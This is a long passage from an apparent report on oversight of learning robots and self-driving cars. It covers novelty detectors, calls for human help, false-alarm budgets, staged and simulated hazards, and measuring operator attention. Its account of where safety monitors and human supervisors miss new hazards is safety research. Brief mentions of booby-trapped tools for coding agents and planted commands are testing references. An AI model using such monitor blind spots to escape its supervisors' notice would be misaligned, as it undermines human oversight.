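Nearly all the danger labels came from kerbs, so all five models learned that danger means a drop in the ground. The operator therefore gets a call about the kerb. At a level crossing, the road surface is flush with the rails, so the models detect no drop and agree that the state is safe, and the operator gets no call. Fifty models trained on the same log would probably agree too, because they would all have the same gap in their training data.

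*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated ensemble members give low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement was a poor signal of unfamiliar images for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Making the members more different helps only up to a point, because ensembles with too much disagreement also disagree about familiar inputs and raise many false alarms, according to *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020).

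Another approach stores the training data and measures how far the current situation is from the nearest examples. *AutoIntervene* does this for a two-armed robot with three cameras. Five times a second, its software looks up the stored moments whose images best match the current ones, judging each match by its worst camera view. It then compares the robot's planned motion with what the robot did at those moments. A check fails if the images or the motion match worse than in 95% of checks on held-out expert demonstrations. After two failed checks in a row, the operator takes control.

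The researchers tested this on opening a lidded box, shifting the box by 5 cm in ten runs and leaving it in place in ten others. They also tested two older methods, RND-DAgger and LazyDAgger. RND-DAgger trains a network to copy a fixed random network on familiar states, then scores a state as more novel the worse the copy is. LazyDAgger predicts how much the robot's action differs from the operator's.

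| Method | Share of needed handovers made | Normal runs with a needless handover |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoIntervene* | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| *AutoIntervene*, comparing motion only | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger | 80% | 9 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 8 of 10 |

Comparing motion alone failed because the robot's plan still looked normal after the box had moved. The full method succeeded ten times out of ten, but that is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about a quarter. A handover also counted as successful if it came up to three seconds after the robot's failed grasp, which would be too late for a robot rolling towards traffic.

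A developer can also train a classifier to separate familiar states from new ones, but training needs examples of both, and developers have no examples of states that haven't been encountered yet. A usual substitute is to contrast expert demonstrations with the states the agent visits during training. The classifier then learns how the agent's behaviour differs from the expert's, but its output is unreliable for a state unlike either.

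### Treating the unfamiliar as bad

Once a detector can identify unfamiliar states, the agent can learn to avoid them. Training the agent to avoid states where humans intervened gives the best possible score to any state where nobody did. *Pessimism* reverses this default by assuming a state is bad unless there is evidence otherwise.

SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), uses a classifier of this kind. If φ is the estimated probability that a state belongs with the demonstrations, the agent's penalty for being in that state is log φ, which is about −0.1 when φ is 0.9 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. Training also lowers the estimated value of an unfamiliar state when it exceeds the value of a similar demonstrated one. Otherwise, an overestimate could lead the agent into states the demonstrations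 don't cover.

The SafeQIL experiments used 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. The demonstrators never broke a safety rule, so their safety cost was zero. The table compares SafeQIL with an ordinary agent trained only for reward, with results averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Safety cost, ordinary agent | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, ordinary agent | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
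|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

Safety costs fell by 30% to 92% but never reached zero. In the circling task, where the only rule was to stay within a boundary, SafeQIL earned about as much reward as the human, but it sometimes crossed the boundary and the human never did. In the other three tasks, it broke the rules and lost most or all of the reward. Pessimism seems to work best when the safe region is simple enough for a few demonstrations to outline.

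Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe another problem for filters that plan with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next. In their example, a simulated car must stay out of two regions, but the training data never show it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving in, it predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot outside. A novelty detector that checks only the predicted state therefore classifies it as familiar. Seo and colleagues instead measure how much an ensemble's predictions differ for the step from one state to the next. They treat highly uncertain steps as failures, so the filter learns to steer away before reaching them.

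### Deciding when to call

An early attempt to extend the 2017 veto scheme shows that an ensemble doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained four veto models on human labels and combined them with a learned model of the agent's movements. Before each action, the software predicted the next several steps and averaged the four models' danger scores at each step. If the highest average exceeded a threshold, a planner chose a different action.

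Looking ahead helps when an agent can't stop at once. In one of five simulated tasks, a puck needed about 12 steps to brake from full speed. Checking only the next action, as the 2017 scheme does, could not reliably keep it safe, while lookahead nearly eliminated catastrophes. In the harder tasks, catastrophes became rarer but did not disappear.

People supplied the labels in three to five hours, partly because they labelled only obstacles and the agent sometimes started next to one. These labels cover a known hazard well, but the design is risky for unknown hazards. Xu and colleagues also rewarded the agent for visiting states where its movement models gave different predictions, unless the veto models scored those states as dangerous. A new hazard that the veto models wrongly scored as safe would therefore attract the agent.

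In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had the robot call a person when a state was novel or risky. They measured novelty by disagreement among an ensemble of policies, and risk by a learned estimate of the chance that the robot would fail to finish from its current state. Risk matters because some familiar states leave little room for error, such as the moment before a ring goes over a peg. The operator chose a budget, here 1% of time steps, and the software set the threshold for each measure at the level that 1% of past states exceeded.

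In the simulated peg task, the trained robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 when a person had decided when to intervene during training. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 trials, but in only 12 of 20 when the researchers removed the novelty test. In a study with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks, compared with 5.1 when people had to notice problems themselves. Having robots call for help can therefore work better than having people watch constantly, at least when one person supervises several robots. However, the budget reflects how often the operator is willing to be disturbed, and the software can't use it to determine how unusual a dangerous state will look.

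An agent can time its calls for help better by learning the supervisor's habits. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a score that is high where the agent's action differs from the expert's and low where they agree. High scores also carry back to earlier states, so the agent can call before a mistake. In a driving simulator, agents trained this way completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 60% for an older method based only on ensemble disagreement. In one example, the ensemble raised no alarm when the car in front suddenly turned right, but did raise one on a curve that the agent could already handle.

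The expert in these tests was another trained network, which had no lapses of attention and could always supply the action it would have taken. A score learned from human interventions would be high where people usually step in and low at the wet metal covers. Such a score is a good way to call for help with dangers the supervisor already recognizes, but it is less promising for new ones.

### A hundred calls an hour

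Suppose the delivery robot makes 10,000 decisions an hour, or about three a second, and its detector wrongly flags 1% of them. The operator then gets 100 false calls an hour. If each takes 20 seconds to deal with, the operator spends 33 minutes of every hour on a single robot. For an operator with eight robots to get no more than ten false calls an hour in total, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 8,000 decisions.

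False alarms tend to come in bursts because consecutive camera images are nearly the same, so 100 flagged decisions might produce only ten or twenty calls for help. Requiring two alarms in a row also removes brief flickers but adds some delay. New hazards are still much rarer than these calls. If the robot meets one every 100 hours, a 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false flags for each new hazard.

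Needless calls for help may still be worth the money. *RESCUE* (2026) shows how to compute the break-even false alarm rate for a robot arm that stops and resets, using ordinary logs. If a needless call costs ten cents of the operator's time, 10,000 of them cost $1,000, much less than a serious collision. But paying for an operator's time doesn't guarantee their attention. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers were far less likely to refuse the commands after 50 prompts. At 100 calls an hour, an operator would reach 50 calls in half an hour.

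Better detectors can reduce false alarms, but only as far as their inputs allow. Take again the 100 metal covers that look identical, 20 of them wet. A filter that uses only the camera can't tell them apart, so to avoid every wet one it must also refuse 80 safe crossings. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) proved a general version of this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. To catch every hazard, a filter must refuse at least all the safe actions that it can't distinguish from hazardous ones. In their navigation test, the design that refused the fewest safe actions used a separate network trained on safety labels. Such a network can keep details that the robot's main network throws away, but it can't recover information that the sensors never captured.

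### Missing nothing new

Saunders and colleagues wrote that an algorithm for deciding when to call the human "must have no false negatives". For every new kind of catastrophe, it has to block the action or make sure a person is watching. This is a much higher standard than good average performance, because one miss at a level crossing could allow the accident the system exists to prevent.

No reported result comes close. The best recent monitors detect failed tasks, which are easier to count than new catastrophes. *RoboMonitor* (2026) caught 11 of 12 failures in simulation and 15 of 18 on a real robot, with no false triggers. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports catching 99% of failures in simulation, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. On a real robot handling cups, the best monitor caught only 8 of 14 failures. It caught all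 six that happened at the second cup but missed all four at the first, because those runs ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

Mathematical guarantees help less than they seem to. *Conformal calibration* uses held-out examples to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate, provided that future cases come from the same source. Seo and colleagues had no examples of unfamiliar steps, so they calibrated on familiar ones. Their guarantee therefore limits how often the filter flags familiar steps as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. Mootz and colleagues do limit missed hazards, but a 1% limit takes at least 99 held-out hazards, and no finite number gives a limit of zero. The limit also applies only to hazards like those held out.

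Detectors that adapt during use don't remove the problem. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts a safety filter as its prediction errors grow, but acknowledges that this method reacts to errors and carries no formal safety guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) acknowledges a similar limitation in a monitor that detects failures only as they occur.

### When the alarm works

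A correct alarm can still come too late. The agent has to get near a hazard before its sensors can register anything unfamiliar, and a hazard it never approaches triggers no alarm. If a robot detects something unfamiliar only once it is on railway tracks, stopping to call for help is the wrong response, because it leaves the robot in the path of trains. The guarantee from Mootz and colleagues therefore requires a fallback that always keeps the robot safe.

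*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports late requests for help in CoinRun, a game in which the agent should collect a coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level learn to run to the end, and keep doing so after the coin moves. Asking for help consistently improved their results, but detectors that monitored the agent's internal state triggered requests only after the mistake. The agent's network apparently didn't represent the coin, so moving it changed nothing those detectors could measure.

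Some hazards look familiar because they are already in the log. The delivery robot has crossed many wet metal covers without an intervention, so an ensemble's predictions would agree that they are safe and a distance check would find close matches. Glass doors at night have the same problem, with 30 encounters in the log. A developer who recorded the operators' attention could partly fix this by counting a state as familiar only if somebody was watching. The robot would then call for help at most glass doors, where operators recognize the danger 80% of the time. The change would do little at the covers, because an operator was usually watching there.

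The supervisor also has to recognize the danger once called. If a detector flags 90% of some new hazard and operators recognize it 30% of the time, together they prevent 27% of the harm. Cai and colleagues assume an expert who behaves correctly, and the theory of asking for help likewise assumes the mentor's answers are right. A real operator's wrong answer can do lasting damage. If the robot asks about a wet cover and the operator lets it cross, the next wet cover is close to an approved state, so the robot will not ask again.

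## Searching for dangerous states on purpose

An agent that asks for help still has to reach a hazard before anyone can teach it about it. Developers can make this happen sooner by creating dangerous states themselves. In the labelling formula, this raises N, the number of encounters, for hazards that ordinary use seldom produces. It also avoids most of the labelling problem, because an engineer who rolls a dummy child in front of a robot knows that the state is dangerous even if no operator reacts.

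Methods differ in how far they take the agent off its normal path. A nudge to the steering produces states that the agent would soon have reached anyway. A simulator can produce pile-ups that have never been recorded, but the developer then has to ask whether anything like them could happen.

### Disturbing a good demonstration

Ordinary demonstrations rarely show how to recover from mistakes. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random errors to the controls while a person demonstrates a task. The person has to keep correcting them, and the corrections become training data.

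The added errors should be about as large as those the trained robot will make. Laskey and colleagues first train a policy on undisturbed demonstrations and measure how far its commands differ from the person's. They set the variance of the added noise to the average squared difference. If the delivery robot's policy typically misses the operator's steering angle by 4 degrees, the method adds random steering errors with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. Policies do worse in use than on the demonstrations, so the method can also scale the noise up. Tripling the variance gives a standard deviation of about 7 degrees.

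Four people with robotics experience used the method to teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle in a cupboard. Each gave ten undisturbed demonstrations, then 30 more under each condition. The robot succeeded 49% of the time when trained without noise, 79% with the noise variance tripled, and 72% with it multiplied by six. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, though Laskey and colleagues suspect that the heavier noise was too much for the people.

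The method also exposes the robot to less danger than DAgger, which lets the partly trained policy control the robot. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the supervisor's reward by about 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less reward than the supervisor.

The noise adds a band of states around the expert's path. At one metre a second, a 7-degree error that lasts a second moves the delivery robot about 12 cm sideways, so the log gains many small drifts towards the kerb and the operator's recoveries from them. The mathematical case for the method depends on every steering command having some chance of occurring. This kind of noise meets that condition in theory, but an error of 60 degrees is nearly nine standard deviations out, with a chance below one in a quadrillion. Steering errors also can't bring the robot to a level crossing on a street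 without a railway.

The mathematics also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the supervisor behaves, which Laskey and colleagues admit may be untrue of people. *Disturbance-Injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (2022) also lists an assumption about how the demonstrator performs under the noise as a key limitation of the method. People can disturb the scene instead, for example by sliding away the box that a robot is about to open. This produces changes that a wobbling gripper never would, but only those that somebody thinks of.

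### Staging the hazard

A tester can reach states further away by starting the agent in them. Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan does this with self-driving cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests Autoware, the software on the Munich van, in 14 kinds of simulated situation.

For cars cutting in, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 real examples from a public data set. They compared how hard the test car has to brake, which depends on the gap and the difference in speed, with how hard human drivers had braked in real cut-ins. A case counts as high-risk if it requires harder braking than about 99% of those drivers used, and as infeasible if it requires harder braking than any of them used. They dropped the trivial and infeasible cases, sampled the high-risk ones most densely, and ran each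 case three times. If the car collided in any run, it failed the whole category.

Autoware passed six of the 14 categories. It hit nobody in 50 cases where a pedestrian used a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of runs where the pedestrian crossed elsewhere. Finding that difference by driving a van on a fixed suburban route might take months.

The way the tests are staged affects the result. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the assessment, also gave Autoware six passes, but in a different set of six categories. Between the two versions, cut-ins and cars drifting over from the next lane went from fail to pass, while turning left across traffic and merging into a roundabout went from pass to fail. The number of test cases fell from 46 to 36 for cut-ins and rose from 53 to 91 for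 left turns. When a single collision fails a category, adding or removing a few cases can reverse the result.

Liu and colleagues also tested a real Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software. They mounted a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a vehicle can drive over without damage, which removes most of the danger of deliberately creating hazardous situations. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but with so few tests its true failure rate could still be as high as about a quarter. They describe the track tests as a demonstration that the procedure works.

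Drawing the hazard into a recording is cheaper. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) renders objects into the path of a car in real logged scenes to test whether driving models react. Its training set uses 1,957 scenes, each with three different objects at several distances ahead. Every hazardous version is paired with a harmless one in which the same object is beside the car's path, so the recorded driving is still safe. Without the harmless versions, a network could learn to brake for any object that looks pasted in. The delivery company could use the same method to draw rails across a familiar street, but a model would learn nothing about trains from the rails alone.

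Software agents are easier to expose to dangerous states safely, because they can wreck a copied workspace without loss. Wu and colleagues staged hazards of this kind by giving coding agents booby-trapped tools.

### The curse of rarity

People can only stage hazards they have already thought of. A search algorithm can look for others, usually in a simulator, but random search is impractical because crashes are so rare. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. When dangerous events are rare and the surroundings can vary in a vast number of ways, almost all the data contain nothing about danger, and the few useful examples are lost among the rest.

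Training updates a network in a direction averaged over examples. Suppose that only one example in 10,000 is critical and the rest add only random noise to the average, which buries the signal. Liu and Feng show that replacing the ordinary examples' contributions with zero keeps the average correct and makes its variance at least 10,000 times smaller, provided that individual critical and ordinary examples make contributions of similar size. In recognizing dangerous objects, ordinary examples often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for imbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

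The curse becomes more severe as the agent improves, just as supervisors of careful agents run out of things to label.

Ordinary road testing also rarely reaches dangerous states. According to Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles, so proving that a car is as safe as a person takes hundreds of millions of miles. They reduce the miles needed by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. The other cars follow a model of human driving learned from real traffic, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest threat makes a hazardous move. The network trains only on critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the steps. A network trained on all the steps in that experiment made no progress.

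A test full of aggressive drivers produces far more crashes than real traffic does, so Feng and colleagues weight each crash to correct for this. For example, if a neighbouring car cuts in at one moment in 100,000 in real traffic, and the test car crashes in a fifth of those cut-ins, then cut-ins cause a crash at one moment in 500,000.

| | Real traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cut-in | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
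| Crashes per million moments | 2 | 20,000 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Weighted crashes per million moments | 2 | 2 |
| Moments needed to see ten crashes | 5 million | 500 |

The weight of a move is its real chance divided by its chance in the test. The weight of a run with several moves is the product of their weights. Here the accelerated test is 10,000 times faster and gives the same answer on average.

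In a simulation of a two-lane highway, ordinary testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, and the accelerated test needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues then ran a real car on two test tracks and fed its software simulated vehicles as if they were on the road around it. The estimates settled after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, where ordinary testing would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million. They report that their method is roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, with the simulation at the low end of that range and the track tests at the high end.

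The weighting works only if every run that could end in a crash has some chance of appearing in the test, which is the overlap condition again. The estimate also depends on how accurate the model of ordinary traffic is. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model predicts, the true crash rate in the example is three times the estimate. If the model gives a move zero probability, its weight is zero, so any crashes it causes add nothing to the estimate, however many the testers provoke.

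A search can also become biased. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on runs it had generated itself, it provoked more and more crashes but underestimated the overall crash rate. They solved this by collecting the training runs with a separate, fixed policy.

### Crashes that nobody staged

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) built this approach into *TeraSim*, an open-source traffic simulator. Each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, a driver may fail to brake after coming within 20 metres of a vehicle that is moving at least 5 metres a second more slowly. Designers define these elements, and the simulator combines them as traffic develops.

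In one run, a car cut in front of a vehicle driven by Autoware, which braked to a complete stop. The other car drove away, Autoware started moving again very slowly, and the car behind ran into it. No tester had planned this sequence, and Autoware would have passed a test that ended at the stop. An operator watching might have seen no reason to take over until the car behind was too close.

The Mcity assessment used TeraSim for its longer test, in which Autoware repeatedly drove a lap of simulated roads. On a small roundabout, another vehicle edged in, and Autoware recalculated its path and then stayed stuck. Fixed scenarios would probably have missed this bug because it occurred only at certain relative positions. Liu and colleagues reported it, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

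Their estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Sun and colleagues had earlier reported 4.16, about 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the difference between those multiples comes from the human rate used, which was 1.86 crashes per million miles in the earlier comparison and 3.00 in the later one. Because the result depends so much on this baseline, the calculation is better for finding faults than for certifying safety.

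The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00 in Michigan. This match in the total is reassuring, but it is partly by design, because the group tunes the frequency of dangerous behaviour to crash statistics. Autoware also received the true positions of all other road users, so the test couldn't find perception failures, such as the vehicles ahead that went missing from the recorded signals in Wang and Zhou's takeovers.

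### Growing hazards from real logs

A developer can build dangerous scenarios from recordings instead of writing them from scratch. *World Engine* (2026) starts with a driving model trained on ordinary logs. For each logged scene, software uses the model to generate a path and checks whether a car following it would hit something or leave the road. About one scene in ten failed this check, 5,340 in all. The system rebuilds such scenes in three dimensions, varies how the other road users behave, and trains the model on the results.

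The check doesn't depend on a supervisor noticing the danger. In the delivery robot's log, it could find the children and glass doors that no operator reacted to, provided the simulator treats glass as solid. It would miss the wet metal covers unless the simulator also modelled grip.

The researchers compared several kinds of extra training on 288 difficult test scenes, each four seconds long. The car passed a scene if it neither crashed nor left the road.

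| Extra training | Scenes passed | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 |
| Ordinary logged scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 |
| Dangerous scenes as recorded | 73.4% | 51.9 |
| Synthetic replays of dangerous scenes | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive simulation of dangerous scenes | 78.0% | 56.7 |
| Interactive simulation with varied traffic | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on more ordinary driving didn't make the car safer in dangerous situations, and neither did training on the dangerous scenes alone. The replays made the car much safer, but it also made much less progress, probably because it learned to hold back. With the full method, the car passed the most scenes and made slightly more progress than before the extra training.

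The researchers also applied the method to Huawei's commercial driving system, whose base model had trained on more than 80,000 hours of driving. In simulation, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 15.8%. On about 200 km of Shanghai roads, the retrained system needed no interventions and the base system needed one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because even if both systems averaged one intervention per 200 km, a drive of that length would have none 37% of the time. The simulated results are much stronger evidence because they cover thousands of cases.

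*World Engine* acknowledges that its search can find only kinds of failure that are already in the logs, so it misses unusual road layouts that no car has recorded. Its images also get worse when the simulated car strays far from the recorded path, and its model of other road users is weakest for pedestrians and cyclists. Several rounds of retraining made a small model unstable, so the researchers used only one round.

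Other simulators generate the images themselves. Waymo (2026) shows a simulation that starts from a real event and continues with generated camera and lidar data as its car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. Such a simulator can depict things the fleet has never met, but it still has to learn how dangerous moments unfold. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving data consist almost entirely of interactions that ended safely. A simulator trained on them may show pedestrians always getting out of the way, which would teach the car that speeding towards them is harmless. The researchers added real accident videos to the training data and tested the resulting system on recordings from a research van in staged pedestrian crossings.

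### Asking about imagined states

People can also label states that exist only as predictions. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST. The method uses a learned model of how the environment responds to the agent's actions, and generates short sequences of behaviour from it. A person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of networks learns to predict the marks. This repeats until the person is satisfied with the predictions, and the agent acts only after that.

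Each round includes four invented sequences:

- one on which the networks disagree as much as possible;
- one with the highest predicted score, to expose bad behaviour that the networks rate as good;
- one with the lowest predicted score, to add clear examples of danger;
- one as different as possible from everything already labelled.

The software chooses each sequence to maximize

J + λ log p

where J measures the quality sought, such as disagreement, p is the probability of the sequence under the learned model, and λ sets how much realism counts.

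In a navigation test, the agent had to reach a goal in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it always started in the lower left, so it rarely came near the trap. In the final test it started in the upper right. Methods that collected feedback only on the agent's real behaviour never learned to detect the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The ReQueST networks recognized every unsafe state, and their agent never entered the trap.

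This trap was easy to generate, because a state in the task is just a point in the square and the software can present any point for labelling. The test worked with λ at zero, which removes the realism term. In a car-racing game played from images, ReQueST worked best at the opposite extreme, where every sequence had to follow the learned model's predictions. In a test with handwritten digits, the agent's normal experience contained only 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4, but the image generator had trained on all ten digits. ReQueST can therefore get labels for a hazard that the agent hasn't met if the generator already covers it. A generator trained on pavement video from a town without a railway is unlikely to produce a convincing level crossing.

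The users in these experiments were simulated and always gave the right label, so the results don't show how well people judge invented footage. Reddy and colleagues also trained the environment model on random actions, which may lead into unsafe states. They argue that one model can be reused for many later tasks, which spreads the risk across them, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the random actions.

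### Testing the supervisor

Planted hazards can also test people. Airport screening systems add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands followed the same principle. For a robot fleet, planted hazards would measure w × r, which is needed for inverse-probability weighting and can't be calculated from an intervention log.

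Suppose the delivery company adds 100 simulated hazards of each kind to its operators' video feeds, at random times and on random robots, including robots that nobody has on screen. The catch rates are invented, and the real labels are the typical ones for 1,000 hours.

| Hazard | Planted hazards caught, of 100 | Real labels | Estimated real encounters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb drop | 86 | 171 | 199 | 186–220 |
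| Child stepping out between cars | 27 | 1 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Slippery metal cover | 5 | 2 | 40 | 18–122 |
| Glass door at night | 8 | 2 | 25 | 13–57 |
| Level crossing | 70 | 0 | 0 | – |

The estimate is the number of real labels divided by the catch rate. The range accounts for uncertainty in the catch rate, which was measured on 100 tests, but not for chance variation in the labels. The range for metal covers is wide because five catches in 100 tests are consistent with any true rate from about 1.6% to 11%. With 50 catches in 1,000 planted covers, the range would narrow to 31–54.

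The company can separate w from r by planting some hazards only for robots that an operator already has on screen. If the catch rate rises sharply, as it does at the glass doors, that suggests a shortage of staff. If it hardly changes, as at the metal covers, that suggests a need for better sensors. The test also shows that operators would usually recognize a level crossing, the only hazard in the table that the robots have never met. It doesn't show how often the robots will meet one after the company expands.

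Planting hazards changes how well operators catch dangers, because people detect failures better when failures are common, and adding 500 to the 274 real dangers nearly triples the number in the operators' feeds. The measured catch rates are therefore probably too high for a fleet without planted hazards. If the company keeps planting them, the measured rates will be accurate, and the planted hazards will also reduce operators' complacency.

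The test itself can also create danger, because an operator who stops a robot for an imaginary child may leave it standing in a real cycle lane. The software could ignore stops that follow a planted hazard, but then it might ignore one meant for a real child. Showing operators recorded clips among their live feeds avoids this, as long as the clips look like live video.

### Hazards that nobody modelled

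All of these methods need a person or a data set to specify what can make a situation dangerous. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving situation into six layers: road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. Their own tests vary mainly the road geometry and the moving objects, so a car could do very well in them and still slide on an icy bend.

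One reply is that much of the harm happens in ordinary conditions. Liu, Yan and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving self-driving cars happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. On that evidence, testing common situations thoroughly is worth the money. But self-driving cars do most of their driving in ordinary conditions, so the figure doesn't show that unusual conditions are less dangerous per mile.

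An agent may also not need an example of every hazard. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and they see promise in large language and vision models that can reason about situations missing from the driving data, though these models can produce false information. They also suggest reducing the number of critical events, for example through defensive driving rules or roadside sensors that detect objects around corners. This would reduce the robot's exposure to known kinds of hazard, such as a child hidden behind a parked car, even where training data are sparse.

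Some missing hazards also appear in records unrelated to the agent. A street map of the new delivery area shows the level crossing before any robot gets there, so the company can stage one, insert one into the operators' feeds, or tell the robots to stay away from the crossing.
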